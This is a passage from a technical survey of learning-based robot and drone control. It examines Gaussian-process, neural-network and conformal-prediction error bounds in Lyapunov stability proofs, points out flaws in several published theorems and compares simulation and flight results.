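Lederer and colleagues apply feedback linearization to a simulated two-joint arm, using 81 training points and control gains of 7 and 15. The arm has four states, so a grid of 81 points would have only three values of each. In the introduction to their 2021 article, they describe this simulation as "an experiment with a robotic manipulator". With λ = 1 and their 2019 error bound for four states, about 13.1σ, the repaired proof bounds each joint's ‖e‖ by about 4.2σ at a gain of 7 and 2.0σ at a gain of 15.

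### Bounding what linearization leaves over

Helwa, Heins and Schoellig (2019) tested a different approach on an industrial arm. They keep a linearizing controller based on a nominal model and use a GP to bound the error in its linearization. An outer controller then compensates for the worst error within that bound. Greeff and Schoellig, in *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Robust Learning-Based Tracking Control using Gaussian Processes*, consider this conservative because the controller never uses the GP to improve the linearization. Their own method uses the GP both to improve the linearization and to bound the error.

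It applies to *differentially flat* systems, in which an output y and its derivatives determine the state and the input. Standard models of quadrotors, cranes and cars with trailers have this property. For such a system with n states, a linearizing controller should make the n-th derivative of y equal to a commanded value v_cmd. With an inexact model the actual value v is different, and the GP learns the difference v_cmd − v as a function of the state and v. To obtain a desired value v_d, the controller commands

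v_cmd = v_d + μ + v_rob

where μ is the GP's prediction and v_rob is a robust correction. The remaining error in v is the GP's error multiplied by the ratio of the nominal to the true input factor. This ratio is unknown, but it depends only on the derivative of the learned function with respect to v. Since the derivative of a GP is another GP, Greeff and Schoellig can compute a bound c on the remaining error from the distribution of a ratio of two correlated Gaussian variables.

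The Lyapunov function is V = eᵀPe, where P comes from a *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard controller that balances error against effort. Let w = BᵀPe, which measures how strongly a push changes V. The correction is

v_rob = −c w/|w| if |w| > ε, and −c w/ε otherwise

This is the boundary layer that replaced discontinuous feedback in the 1980s, except that the data now determine its strength c. V decreases whenever ‖e‖ exceeds √(cε/2m), where m is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix determined by the regulator's settings.

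In their inverted pendulum simulation, ε = 0.1 and m = 10, so the ball has a radius of 0.07√c and the smallest level set containing it extends to 0.24√c. Inside the layer, the correction raises the gain on the angle error from 10 to 10 + 10c, so this controller also becomes stiffer as uncertainty grows. A constant error of size c would leave an offset of c/(10 + 10c), which is below 0.1 radians for every c, while the theorem's limit grows with √c.

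The paper claims that the theorem's guarantee holds for the whole trajectory with probability above 1 − δ, but it computes the bound c separately for each state, and each bound holds with that probability only at its own state. The guarantee therefore requires a uniform error bound, which the paper does not provide.

The tests are again simulations. For one pendulum trajectory, the paper plots the computed bound next to the actual error. The other simulated system is a quadrotor that moves only sideways, with a nominal model that ignores drag. The GP was trained on 500 points from the reference 2 sin t, and the controller then had to track 0.4t sin(ωt) for ten seconds. From ω = 1.3 upwards, the controller without the robust correction could become unstable. In those cases, the full method's average error was 40 to 75 percent lower than with the version that only bounds the mismatch. When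 the GP instead learned from the latest 100 points during the flight, the full method's average error was 50 to 65 percent lower than with the bound-only version and 27 to 37 percent lower than with the correction-only version.

The simulated quadrotor cannot follow parts of these references. Its maximum sideways acceleration is 10 m/s² and its drag coefficient is 3 per second, so its top speed is 3.3 m/s. The reference reaches 3.8 m/s for ω = 1 and 5.0 m/s for ω = 1.4. Some of the reported error would therefore occur with any controller.

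### Choosing a quadrotor's gains

Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026), in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, study a full quadrotor with twelve error components for position, velocity, attitude and angular velocity. They start from an existing controller that works without disturbances and use a GP to predict the unknown forces and torques. They aim to find the least aggressive feedback that keeps the final error within a tolerance E. Aggressiveness here means how strongly thrust and torques react to a small tracking error.

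The guarantee is a *practical exponential bound*:

‖e(t)‖ ≤ γ₁ exp(−γ₂ t) ‖e(0)‖ + E

The proof assumes a function V = eᵀPe that satisfies V̇ ≤ −c₁‖e‖² without disturbances and whose gradient is at most c₂‖e‖. The model error must then satisfy η ≤ c₁E/(2c₂). Better models or suitable gains are supposed to meet this condition, so one could compensate for the other.

For the quadrotor's vertical motion, the paper's motivating example, higher gains barely increase the model error that the condition allows. The ratio c₁/c₂ is below one half for every choice of gains and P, so the allowed error never exceeds E/4, which is 0.025 m/s² for a tolerance E of 0.1. But a position gain of 8 would hold the height to within 0.1 m against a constant model error of 0.8 m/s². The condition is so strict because it uses the whole gradient of V, although the model error affects only the acceleration. Using only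 the derivative of V with respect to velocity, as in the single-joint proof, would restore the benefit of higher gains.

Two steps of the proof also need correcting. A trajectory can leave the ball of radius E even though V decreases whenever ‖e‖ exceeds E/2, because this decrease only keeps the trajectory inside level sets of V. The correct final radius is (E/2)√(λmax/λmin), where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. For the joint with k_c = 4 and λ = 2, this equals 1.6E. The stated decay rate γ₂ has the smallest eigenvalue in its denominator instead of the largest, which makes it ten times too large in the same example.

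A third problem is that a quadrotor's rotors can push only along the body's vertical axis, so they cannot directly cancel a sideways wind, even if the GP predicts it perfectly. In that case the GP's error is zero but the remaining disturbance is not, which contradicts the proof's claim that the remaining disturbance is at most a constant times the GP's error. Real controllers tilt the quadrotor to resist the wind, which takes time, and the proof does not account for this step.

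The simulation checks whether the position error is at most 0.1 m at the end of a 20-second flight. These are the results for the stronger of two disturbance levels:

| | Low gains | High gains | Highest gains tested | Low gains with GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position gain scale | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Final position error (m) | 0.351 | 0.190 | 0.134 | 0.028 |
| Rate of change of torque, first 3 s (N·m/s) | 5.7 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 6.1 |

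Without a GP, the controller did not meet the tolerance at any tested gain. Adding a GP let it meet the tolerance at the lowest gain, with little extra control activity. Online learning reduced the final error only slightly further, to 0.025 m.

The simulation makes learning easier than a real flight would. One of the GP's 20 input features is the strength of the disturbance, which would be unknown in real wind, and the training data came from the same two disturbance levels as the tests. The simulation also doesn't test the theorem, because Colombo and colleagues chose the gains by simulating a range of values rather than from the error bound. They list hardware experiments as future work.

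### Position and attitude of a vehicle

Yago Nieto, Anahory Simoes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-quaternion learning control for autonomous vehicle trajectory tracking with safety guarantees*, consider vehicles that accept velocity commands directly, as many drones and omnidirectional robots do. Lower-level loops handle forces and inertia. A *dual quaternion* is a set of eight numbers that represents position and attitude together. Its attitude part includes a vector δq and a number δq₀. If the vehicle is rotated by an angle θ from its desired attitude, ‖δq‖ = sin(θ/2) and |δq₀| = cos(θ/2).

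Two GP models predict disturbances to the angular and linear velocities, and the controller subtracts the predictions. With δp for the position error, the Lyapunov function is

V = ‖δq‖² + ½‖δp‖²

For a suitable gain constant k and a constant d that depends on the model errors, the proof obtains

V̇ ≤ −k (|δq₀| ‖δq‖² + ‖δp‖²) + d

The paper concludes that V eventually stays below M, the largest value of V on the set where the right-hand side is not negative. It calls this ultimate boundedness "in probability", meaning that one uniform error bound holds with a chosen probability and, if it does, the limit on V holds at all later times.

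The bound is too wide to be useful. When the attitude error θ is 180 degrees, δq₀ is zero, so the attitude term in V̇ vanishes and this state always belongs to the set. M is therefore 1 + d/(2k), even though ‖δq‖² is at most 1. The theorem allows every attitude, and even with a perfect model it allows a position error of 1.41 m.

Treating attitude and position separately repairs the result. The factor |δq₀| also multiplies the attitude model error, but the published proof replaces it by 1 there. If we keep it, the attitude part satisfies

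d/dt ‖δq‖² ≤ |δq₀| ‖δq‖ (η_ω − k_ω ‖δq‖)

where η_ω bounds the angular velocity error and k_ω is the attitude gain. If η_ω is below k_ω, the attitude error eventually satisfies sin(θ/2) ≤ η_ω/k_ω, up to an arbitrarily small margin, from every start other than an exact half-turn. A ratio of 0.1 limits it to 11.5 degrees. The position error likewise ends up within η_v/k_v, where η_v and k_v are the corresponding values for position.

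The theorem should also claim a probability of 98 percent instead of 99, because if each of the two error bounds holds with probability 99 percent, both are only guaranteed to hold with probability 98 percent. The proof drops the Gaussian noise in the disturbance model. If that noise acts on the vehicle continuously, no fixed limit on the position error can hold forever.

The simulated disturbance represents a magnetic anomaly that causes compass errors and makes the vehicle lose height. The table gives mean absolute errors for 40-second flights, with 16 runs for each type of trajectory.

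| Trajectory | Attitude, no GP | Attitude, with GP | Position, no GP | Position, with GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure eight | 0.0195 | 0.0039 | 0.112 | 0.038 |
| Circle | 0.0210 | 0.0044 | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| Rising spiral | 0.0212 | 0.0045 | 0.129 | 0.046 |

The GP reduced attitude errors by about 80 percent and position errors by 60 to 66 percent. Yago Nieto and colleagues did not evaluate M or compare it with these errors. Their only hardware test measured timing on a small onboard computer, which ran the control loop at 100 Hz and updated the GP at 20 Hz.

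The simulations also depart from the theorem's assumptions. They use a sparse approximation to the GP, while the error bound applies to the exact GP. In the first simulation, the anomaly sits at the centre of a figure-eight track, but the GP's inputs are errors relative to the reference, so the same input can occur with or without the disturbance, depending on where the vehicle is. The GP compensates by continually relearning from its latest 2,000 samples, but the theorem requires learning to stop eventually.

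### Choosing the input from the Lyapunov condition

In all of these designs, the engineer chooses a controller and then looks for a Lyapunov function. The engineer can instead start with a *control Lyapunov function*, which is a function V such that, at every state except the target, some input makes V decrease. The controller then computes such an input at each moment.

For one input and known dynamics, let a(x) be the rate of change of V without any input plus a constant times V, and let h(x) be the effect of one unit of input on V̇. Li and Sun (2023), in *Safe Stabilization with Model Uncertainties*, use a version of Sontag's universal formula,

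u = −(a + κζ)/h, with ζ = √(a² + φh⁴)

where φ is a non-negative function and κ sets how fast V must fall. This input makes a + hu equal to −κζ. Unlike methods that solve an optimization problem at every step, the formula takes very little computation. Li and Sun allow any non-negative κ, but κ must not exceed 1. Where h is zero and a is negative, the condition becomes a ≤ −κ|a|, which fails for larger κ, and the command grows without limit near such states.

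Their unknown term ω(x) adds ∇V·ω to V̇, and a GP with an error bound η limits it. To guarantee that V falls for every ω within the bound, we replace a(x) by

a(x) + ∇V·μ(x) + ‖∇V‖ η(x)

How close the state can get to its target then depends on where the uncertainty enters the dynamics. In a robot joint, the uncertainty affects only the acceleration, which the motor also controls. The uncertain term is |h|η, which vanishes wherever the input has no effect, so a suitable input always exists. But that input has to jump by 2η when h changes sign. Smoothing the jump leaves an ultimate bound on the distance to the target, as with the boundary layer.

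Li and Sun allow uncertainty in every state equation, which is harder to overcome. With k_c = 4 and λ = 2, the input has no effect on the V from the earlier worked example when the velocity error is −0.44 times the angle error. If the equation for the angle is also uncertain by up to η₁, V is certain to fall at these states only if the angle error exceeds 2.25η₁. Closer to the target, no controller can guarantee a decrease.

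The full method also includes a barrier condition that keeps the state in a safe region. Li and Sun illustrate the method with a simulation of adaptive cruise control.

### Trajectories that converge to each other

Ultimate boundedness compares a trajectory with its reference. *Incremental input-to-state stability* compares two trajectories x and x′ of the same closed loop, with external inputs v and v′:

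distance at time t ≤ β(initial distance, t) + γ(largest ‖v − v′‖)

The functions β and γ have the same properties as in ordinary input-to-state stability, so two trajectories with the same input must converge to each other.

*Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization* (November 2026), by P Sangeerth, Poulomee Ghosh and Pushpak Jagtap, proves this for a learned model. The idea is easiest to see with one state. Under the control u = −μ(x) − λx + v, the system ẋ = f(x) + u becomes

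ẋ = −λx + v + m(x), where m = f − μ is the model error

The difference D between two trajectories then obeys

Ḋ = −λD + (v − v′) + m(x) − m(x′)

An earlier design by members of the same group bounded the two model errors separately. If each is at most η, their difference can be as large as 2η, which leaves a permanent offset of 2η/λ in the guarantee. The new proof instead uses a limit L on how fast the model error changes with the state. This makes |m(x) − m(x′)| at most L|D|, which goes to zero as the trajectories converge. For equal inputs, D then decays at a rate of at least λ − L.

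The limit L comes from the GP too. The paper shows that each derivative of the model error is at most the usual factor β times the posterior standard deviation of that derivative. This bound holds whenever the norm-based error bound holds, so it does not increase the failure probability.

Trajectories can converge to each other without converging to the target. With λ = 2 and a constant model error of 0.5, all trajectories converge to 0.25, although the target is zero. The new result shows that the closed loop's behaviour is repeatable, but ultimate boundedness is still needed to limit how far it is from the target.

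The full controller also keeps the state inside a chosen safe set. It stretches the coordinates so that the boundary of the set lies infinitely far away, and the proof establishes that the state remains bounded in the new coordinates. The stretching amplifies the model error near the boundary, so the gain λ must be large enough to outweigh the amplified error.

The method requires at least as many independent inputs as states. This excludes the robot joint, which has two states and one motor, but a vehicle that accepts commands for all its linear and angular velocities can qualify.

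Both tests simulate systems with two states and two inputs, a Van der Pol oscillator and the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. The GP learned from 1,500 noisy samples, and the guarantee holds with 99.8 percent confidence. In the paper's plots of both tests, the distance between two trajectories stays below the certified bound. For the oscillator, this bound halves every 2.5 seconds. A more direct estimate from the same inequality proves a bound that halves every 1.3 seconds, so the last step of the published proof loses about half of the decay rate.

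The gain conditions require a very accurate model. With the published settings, the certified model error can be at most 0.019 for the oscillator and 0.015 for the Lotka–Volterra system, everywhere in the safe set. Since the factor β is above 3.7 at this confidence, the GP's standard deviation must be below about 0.005 throughout the set. The error bounds held in all 200 repetitions of the learning step, each with an independent data set. However, the bounds depend on the RKHS norm of the unknown function, which was estimated from the simulation model. An engineer with a real machine would not have that model.

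## When the learned model is a neural network

A Gaussian process gives a standard deviation σ(x) along with its estimate, and the proofs so far build the error bound η(x) from σ(x). A neural network trained in the usual way gives only an estimate. Its training error measures the fit at the data points and does not bound the error elsewhere.

The Lyapunov argument stays the same. If the error in the learned model of the robot joint never exceeds η, the filtered error r still ends up within about η/k_c of zero. The difficulty is finding η, which an engineer can assume, derive from smoothness, or calibrate on test runs.

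### Adapting the weights during operation

In the 1990s, Frank Lewis and co-workers at the University of Texas at Arlington developed controllers whose networks learn while the machine runs. In the simplest version, only the output weights change. The model is μ(x) = ŵᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is a list of fixed functions and ŵ the list of adjustable weights. The proof assumes that some ideal weights w exist for which

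f(x) = wᵀφ(x) + ε(x), with |ε(x)| ≤ ε̄ on a set X

With w̃ = w − ŵ for the weight error, the filtered error of the joint obeys

ṙ = w̃ᵀφ(x) + ε(x) − k_c r

Learning can remove the first term but not the second. The Lyapunov function gets an extra term for the weight error:

V = r²/2 + ‖w̃‖²/(2γ)

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. The ideal weights are constant, so w̃ changes at the same rate as ŵ with the opposite sign, and

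V̇ = −k_c r² + r ε(x) + w̃ᵀ(φ(x) r − ŵ̇/γ)

The update law ŵ̇ = γφ(x)r makes the last bracket zero without requiring knowledge of w̃. It is derived from the Lyapunov function rather than from minimizing a prediction error. With this law, V decreases whenever |r| exceeds ε̄/k_c.

This is not yet a proof of ultimate boundedness, because V also depends on the weight error. The set where V may rise is a strip around r = 0 that extends to arbitrarily large w̃, and inside it the weights can drift without limit. The standard remedy is a leak that pulls the weights towards zero:

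ŵ̇ = γ(φ(x) r − κŵ)

The derivative now satisfies

V̇ ≤ −aV + ε̄²/(2k_c) + κ‖w‖²/2

where a is the smaller of k_c and κγ. If adaptation is fast enough that κγ is at least k_c, |r| eventually stays below any number above

√( ε̄²/k_c² + κ‖w‖²/k_c )

For example, if k_c = 2, ε̄ = 0.05, ‖w‖ = 2, κ = 0.1 and γ = 20, the bound is 0.45, although a network with ideal weights would achieve 0.025. Almost all of the bound comes from the leak. Reducing κ to 0.001 and raising γ to 2,000 lowers the bound to 0.051, but such fast adaptation also makes the weights follow the noise in the measured r.

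Lewis and co-workers usually made the leak proportional to |r|, so that the weights do not fade while tracking is good. In that version, V̇ is zero whenever r is zero, however wrong the weights are. The errors remain bounded, but at those states V does not have the definite rate of decrease that the theorem on ultimate boundedness requires.

An engineer cannot compute either bound in advance, because ε̄ and ‖w‖ are properties of the unknown function f. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network can make ε̄ as small as desired on a closed, bounded set, but it does not give the required size or weights. A GP bound can also contain an unknown constant, the RKHS norm B. Unlike the adaptive bound, which has no term computed from data, the GP bound multiplies B by σ(x), which the engineer can compute and can reduce by taking measurements.

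If the hidden layers also adapt, the output depends nonlinearly on their weights, so the cancellation works only to first order and the remaining terms add to ε. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that neural adaptive control was mostly limited to shallow networks without pretraining. Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida extended it to deep networks, first by adapting the output layer in real time while retraining the inner layers in the background, then in 2022 with Lyapunov-based update laws for every layer. The 2022 proof shows that the tracking error converges to zero, using a discontinuous feedback term like the −d̄ sign(r) of older robust controllers. The gain of this term has to exceed the leftover approximation error, so the unknown constant now appears in the gain condition instead of the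 error bound.

### Limiting how fast the network can change

When a drone lands, its rotors push air against the ground, and the extra lift can keep it from touching down. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a deep network to predict this force from the drone's height, velocity, attitude and motor commands. The training data came from about 350 seconds of manual flight by an expert pilot, and the target was the measured force minus gravity and nominal thrust. The controller subtracts the predicted force, as in feedback linearization.

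*Spectral normalization* limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. The activation function max(·, 0) does not amplify changes, and a layer's weight matrix amplifies them by at most its largest singular value, so the product of these singular values bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For example, a network with four hidden layers and an output layer has five weight matrices, and if the largest singular value of each is 3, the bound is 3⁵ = 243. Spectral normalization rescales each matrix during training so that the product equals a chosen number L_a.

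If the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_a and f has a known Lipschitz constant L_f, the model error at a distance h from a data point is at most the error at that point plus (L_f + L_a)h. In the pendulum joint example, L_f is 1 and the measurements at angles 0 and 1 have noise of at most 0.1. If a network with L_a = 1 fits both measurements exactly, its error is at most 0.1 at those angles, so the bound is 1.1 at an angle of 0.5 and 4.1 at −2. The deterministic kernel bound gave 0.42 and 2.2 at the same two angles.

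Shi and colleagues assume rather than prove that the network's error stays below a constant ε_m on a bounded set of states and commands. They justify this assumption by observing that deep networks generalize well to new data from almost the same distribution. Their proof uses the Lipschitz limit for a different purpose.

The predicted force depends on the motor commands, and the controller uses the predicted force to compute those commands. To break this loop, the controller inserts the previous command into the network. Repeating this step can converge or diverge. For example, solving u = 1 − 0.5u by repeated insertion from u = 0 gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, which approaches the solution 2/3, but for u = 1 − 2u it gives 1, −1, 3, −5 and diverges. For the drone, each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most L_a σ(B₀⁻¹), where B₀ is the matrix that turns squared motor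 speeds into thrust and torques, and σ(B₀⁻¹) is the largest singular value of its inverse. If this product is below 1, the procedure is a *contraction* and is certain to converge.

In flight, the drone moves on after every step, so the command in the network is always slightly old. Let s be the filtered error of the position, a vector version of r. Shi and colleagues assume that the command changes by at most ρ‖s‖ per step, which changes the prediction by at most L_aρ‖s‖. With V = m‖s‖²/2, where m is the drone's mass and k_v the smallest feedback gain,

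V̇ ≤ −(k_v − L_aρ)‖s‖² + ε_m‖s‖

If k_v exceeds L_aρ, ‖s‖ therefore converges to a ball of radius

ε_m / (k_v − L_aρ)

Dividing by λ, the smallest gain in the definition of s, gives the limit on the position error. This limit has the same form as the joint's bound η/(k_cλ), but with a somewhat smaller effective gain.

The assumption about the command is too strong. When the drone is exactly on its reference, s = 0, so the assumption forbids any change of thrust, even if the reference accelerates. The paper's supporting argument bounds the change by a small constant c, not by a multiple of ‖s‖. Allowing a change of up to ρ‖s‖ + c repairs the theorem and adds L_a c to ε_m in the formula.

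Lowering L_a makes the contraction condition easier to meet but can increase ε_m. If the true force changes by J over a distance w, the network's output changes by at most L_a w, so the model error must be at least (J − L_a w)/2 at one end. This matters where the ground effect changes abruptly, such as at the edge of a table.

Shi and colleagues tested both situations on a real 1.47 kg drone. In ten landings, the controller without a network stopped about 13 cm above the ground, while Neural Lander reached the ground and reduced sideways drift by up to 90 percent. Replacing the network with a linear model did not reduce the height error enough for the drone to land. In a second task, the drone followed an ellipse that passed just above a table and beyond its edge. A network trained for that space reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 cm. Without spectral normalization, the network could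 produce unexpected commands that crashed the drone. The crashes are good evidence for limiting the Lipschitz constant, but the flights do not test the theorem's radius, which depends on the assumed ε_m.

*Neural-Swarm* (2020) applies the same normalization to networks that model the forces between drones flying close together.

### Neural-Fly: deep features and adaptive weights

Neural Lander's network is fixed after training, so it cannot adapt to changes in the wind. In Neural-Fly, O'Connell and colleagues write the unknown force as φ(x)a. The deep network φ, trained in advance and spectrally normalized, captures how the force depends on the drone's motion, and a short list of adaptive weights a captures the wind.

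The training data were 12 minutes of flight in six constant wind speeds from 0 to 6.1 m/s. A drone leans into the wind, so an ordinary network could infer the wind from the drone's pitch and fail when the same pitch occurs for another reason. To prevent this, a second network learns to predict the wind condition from the output of φ, and the training of φ penalizes outputs that make this prediction easy.

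During flight, only the weights change, according to a law with three terms. One is the Lyapunov term from adaptive control, which depends on the tracking error. Another is a leak. The remaining one corrects the difference between the predicted force and the force computed from measured acceleration, so the weights can improve even when the tracking error is small. With κ for the leak rate, the position error converges to a ball whose radius is at most the largest value over time of

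C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ν‖ + C₃(κ‖a‖ + ‖ȧ‖)

where d is the part of the force that φ cannot represent with any weights, ν is the measurement noise, and ȧ is how fast the ideal weights change with the wind. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the network and the gains. As before, the leak costs a term that grows with the ideal weights, but it means that the drone's flight path doesn't have to reveal every weight. An engineer still can't compute the radius without knowing d and a.

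In the main test, a 2.6 kg drone flew six laps of a figure eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives mean position errors in centimetres. The two established adaptive methods, INDI and L₁ control, estimate the unknown force directly without modelling how it depends on the drone's motion.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | 8.5 + 2.4 sin t m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear control with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
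| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L₁ adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly's adaptation without a network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Adding the network to the adaptation law reduced the error by 43 percent in the changing wind. The error tripled as the wind increased from zero to 12.1 m/s, twice the fastest wind in the training data, but stayed lower than every other controller's. The 85 cm wide drone also flew through 110 cm wide gates in a lighter wind. Outdoors, its mean error was 7.5 cm.

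O'Connell and colleagues estimate that the position measurement alone accounts for about 1 cm of error. They attribute much of the rest to computing and communication delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds and to the lag of the attitude controller. The theorem covers neither the delays nor the lag, so the measured errors don't test its radius. They are still much stronger evidence that the method works than the simulations behind most GP controllers.

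### Calibrating the error on test runs

*Conformal prediction* treats the network as a black box and replaces the assumed error bound with one computed from test data. For the robot joint, the engineer fixes the network and the controller, carries out n new runs of length T, and records the largest model error of each run as its *score*. If q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, then the largest model error of the next run is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

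The proof assumes only that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. Independent runs with randomly drawn starting states and references satisfy this condition. The method does not require a kernel, an RKHS norm, or any assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Coverage of 95 percent requires at least 19 runs, and coverage of 99 percent requires at least 99.

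The limit on |r(t)| from the section on ultimate boundedness then has q in place of d̄. It holds up to time T if the model error stays below q during the run.

This guarantee is weaker than one from a uniform error bound. It covers only the states that the new run visits, not every state in a set, and it holds only if the run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. It does not cover a load that the gripper never carried during calibration. The sampled-function tubes of Tokmak and colleagues hold at every point of a grid, but they require a distribution from which to sample the unknown function.

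The guarantee also ends at time T, whereas ultimate boundedness concerns all later times. If an engineer divides an hour of operation into 360 ten-second runs, 95 percent coverage still allows up to 18 of them, on average, to exceed the threshold.

The 95 percent coverage is an average over calibration sets. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) shows that the coverage varies from one set to another according to a beta distribution. With 19 runs per set, coverage is below 90 percent for about 14 percent of sets. With 540 runs, it usually lies between 93 and 97 percent.

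For a fixed controller, the engineer can more simply calibrate the filtered error directly, using the largest |r| in each run as the score. If all runs start with r = 0, the resulting limit is never larger than q/k_c, because |r| is at most 1/k_c times the largest model error in every calibration run. The Lyapunov argument is still useful for describing how a large initial error decays and for estimating the effect of a different gain. But changing the gain also changes the runs, so the engineer has to calibrate again.

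### Conformal tubes around a trajectory

Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the calculation to nonlinear systems using contraction theory, which studies whether neighbouring trajectories approach each other. They measure the distance between the state and its reference with a matrix M(x) that varies over the state space. If the nominal system contracts at a rate λ and the eigenvalues of M never exceed m̄, the distance approaches

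√m̄ q/λ

or falls below it with probability at least 1 − α, up to time T. The scores come from runs with the final controller, and they include any part of the disturbance that the motors cannot cancel.

Wei and colleagues first simulated a system with three states, training the neural network on 1,260 runs and using another 540 for calibration. Of 245 test runs, 96.7 percent stayed inside the 95 percent tube, while most runs without the network's correction left it. In the second simulation, all ten test flights of a small aircraft stayed inside the tube, but this is weak evidence because it would happen about 35 percent of the time even if the true coverage were only 90 percent. Using the tube to plan new references changes the distribution of runs, so Wei and colleagues propose reserving part of the calibration data for a second calibration.

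*Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Hirano and Tsukamoto, 2026) uses a learned map to transform the state into a larger set of coordinates in which the dynamics are almost linear. It calibrates the remaining error of single time steps and requires each of K steps to fail with probability at most α/K. For 500 steps and 95 percent confidence, this takes at least 9,999 single-step scores, whereas calibrating on whole runs would take only 19 runs.

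Hirano and Tsukamoto's radius for the plain feedback controller is also too small. The design condition makes the squared error shrink by a factor γ per step, so the error itself shrinks by √γ. Their formula divides by 1 − γ when it should divide by 1 − √γ. The correct radius is 1 + √γ times larger, which is almost twice as large when the decay is slow. Besides simulations, they tested the method on a real flapping-wing drone, where their controller sent target positions to the drone's low-level controller.

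*Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (2025) also combines conformal prediction with contraction analysis, but for walking robots. One reason it gives for not relying on a Gaussian process is that the kernel assumptions may lead to underestimating the terrain error.

### When the threshold changes the controller

In the examples so far, the engineer chooses the controller first and then calculates the radius. Hsu and Tsukamoto instead build the threshold q into the controller. At every state, the input must make V fall at a rate of at least c₃V for every model error up to q. Li and Sun's method does the same with η in place of q. If the model error stays below q, the state then converges to the target rather than ending up within some radius of it.

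As in that method, the input has to jump if q is positive. For the one-state system ẋ = u + error with V = x²/2, u must be at most −q just above the target and at least q just below it. The theorem requires a continuous controller, so it applies only if q is zero.

Another result by Hsu and Tsukamoto avoids the problem by allowing a small violation of the condition. If the violation is at most v, V ends up near v/c₃, which is an ordinary ultimate bound. In the one-state example, if q = 1, c₃ = 2, and the input crosses over smoothly within 0.1 of the target, the violation is at most 0.025 and |x| ends up within about 0.16 of zero. In general, the violation is unknown, and Hsu and Tsukamoto calibrate it on a second set of runs.

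Using q in the controller causes another problem, which Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. The runs after calibration follow a different controller from the runs during calibration, so the two are no longer exchangeable. In their example, the true dynamics are ẋ = −(1 + x)u, but the model is ẋ = u, which has the wrong sign. The state must stay at or above zero. During calibration, the constant input −0.3 moves the state upwards for two seconds from every start between 0 and 1, so all runs are safe, and the 90 percent threshold for the model error is 1.34. The new controller uses this threshold as a safety margin and applies a large input in the direction the model predicts is safe. In every run, this drives the state below zero and the model error above the threshold.

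Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the method by changing the controller in small steps, with new calibration runs at each step. The next margin must cover the latest threshold plus the largest increase in model error that changing the controller could cause. Suppose changing the margin by one unit changes the largest model error of any run by at most 0.2. If the current margin is 1 and the new threshold is 0.5, the next margin can be about 0.58, but not 0.5, because reducing the margin to 0.5 could raise the error by 0.1. They prove that the margins settle near a fixed value, up to sampling error, if this sensitivity (0.2 in the example) is below one third. Each step has a finite-time guarantee, but their stability theorem, unlike their safety theorem, again assumes a continuous controller that cannot exist near the target.

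The sensitivity depends on the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics, and its theoretical bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. This method therefore requires a smoothness assumption when the controller changes, although conformal prediction requires none for a fixed controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data, which adds another failure probability.

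Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration data that resemble the current situation. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) uses it in predictive control to obtain error bounds that vary with the state and the input, and *Neural Barriers* (2026) recalibrates during operation from a queue of recent data. The weights reduce the loss of coverage but do not eliminate it. The guaranteed coverage still falls by a weighted sum of distances between the old and new score distributions, and an engineer cannot compute those distances before seeing the new situation.

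## When the assumptions fail

The stability proof depends on premises about the kernel, the sensors, the motor and the plant. If one of them is false, the joint may still track well, but the computed radius is no longer a guaranteed bound on the error. All the premises can be checked together, because they imply that V = r²/2 must fall while |r| is above η/k_c. If |r| does not fall there, at least one premise is false. The check does not identify which one, and if η is nine or ten standard deviations wide, it detects only large failures.

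### A kernel fitted to too little data

The GP bounds multiply σ(x) by a factor, and σ(x) depends on the length scale ℓ, which users normally fit by maximum likelihood. Suppose an engineer measures the frictionless pendulum at the angles 1.07 and 2.07, half a radian below and above the horizontal. Gravity has the same effect at both angles, so both readings are about −0.88. With s = 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the likelihood keeps rising as ℓ grows, because a constant function best explains two equal readings.

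For very large ℓ, the GP predicts −0.88 at every angle, with a standard deviation of 0.07. On the opposite side, at −1.57, the true value is +1, 27 standard deviations from the prediction. With ℓ = 1, the standard deviation there would be 1.0 and the error about as large. Both models fit the two readings well, and the readings are only six times more likely under an infinite length scale than under ℓ = 1, so a measurement somewhere else would be needed to detect the mistake.

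Lederer and colleagues (2021) propose restricting the fit with prior knowledge. The engineer roughly estimates the largest value and slope of f, and the optimizer rejects kernel settings under which random functions would be too small or too flat. They tested the method in two simulations with 1,000 runs each.

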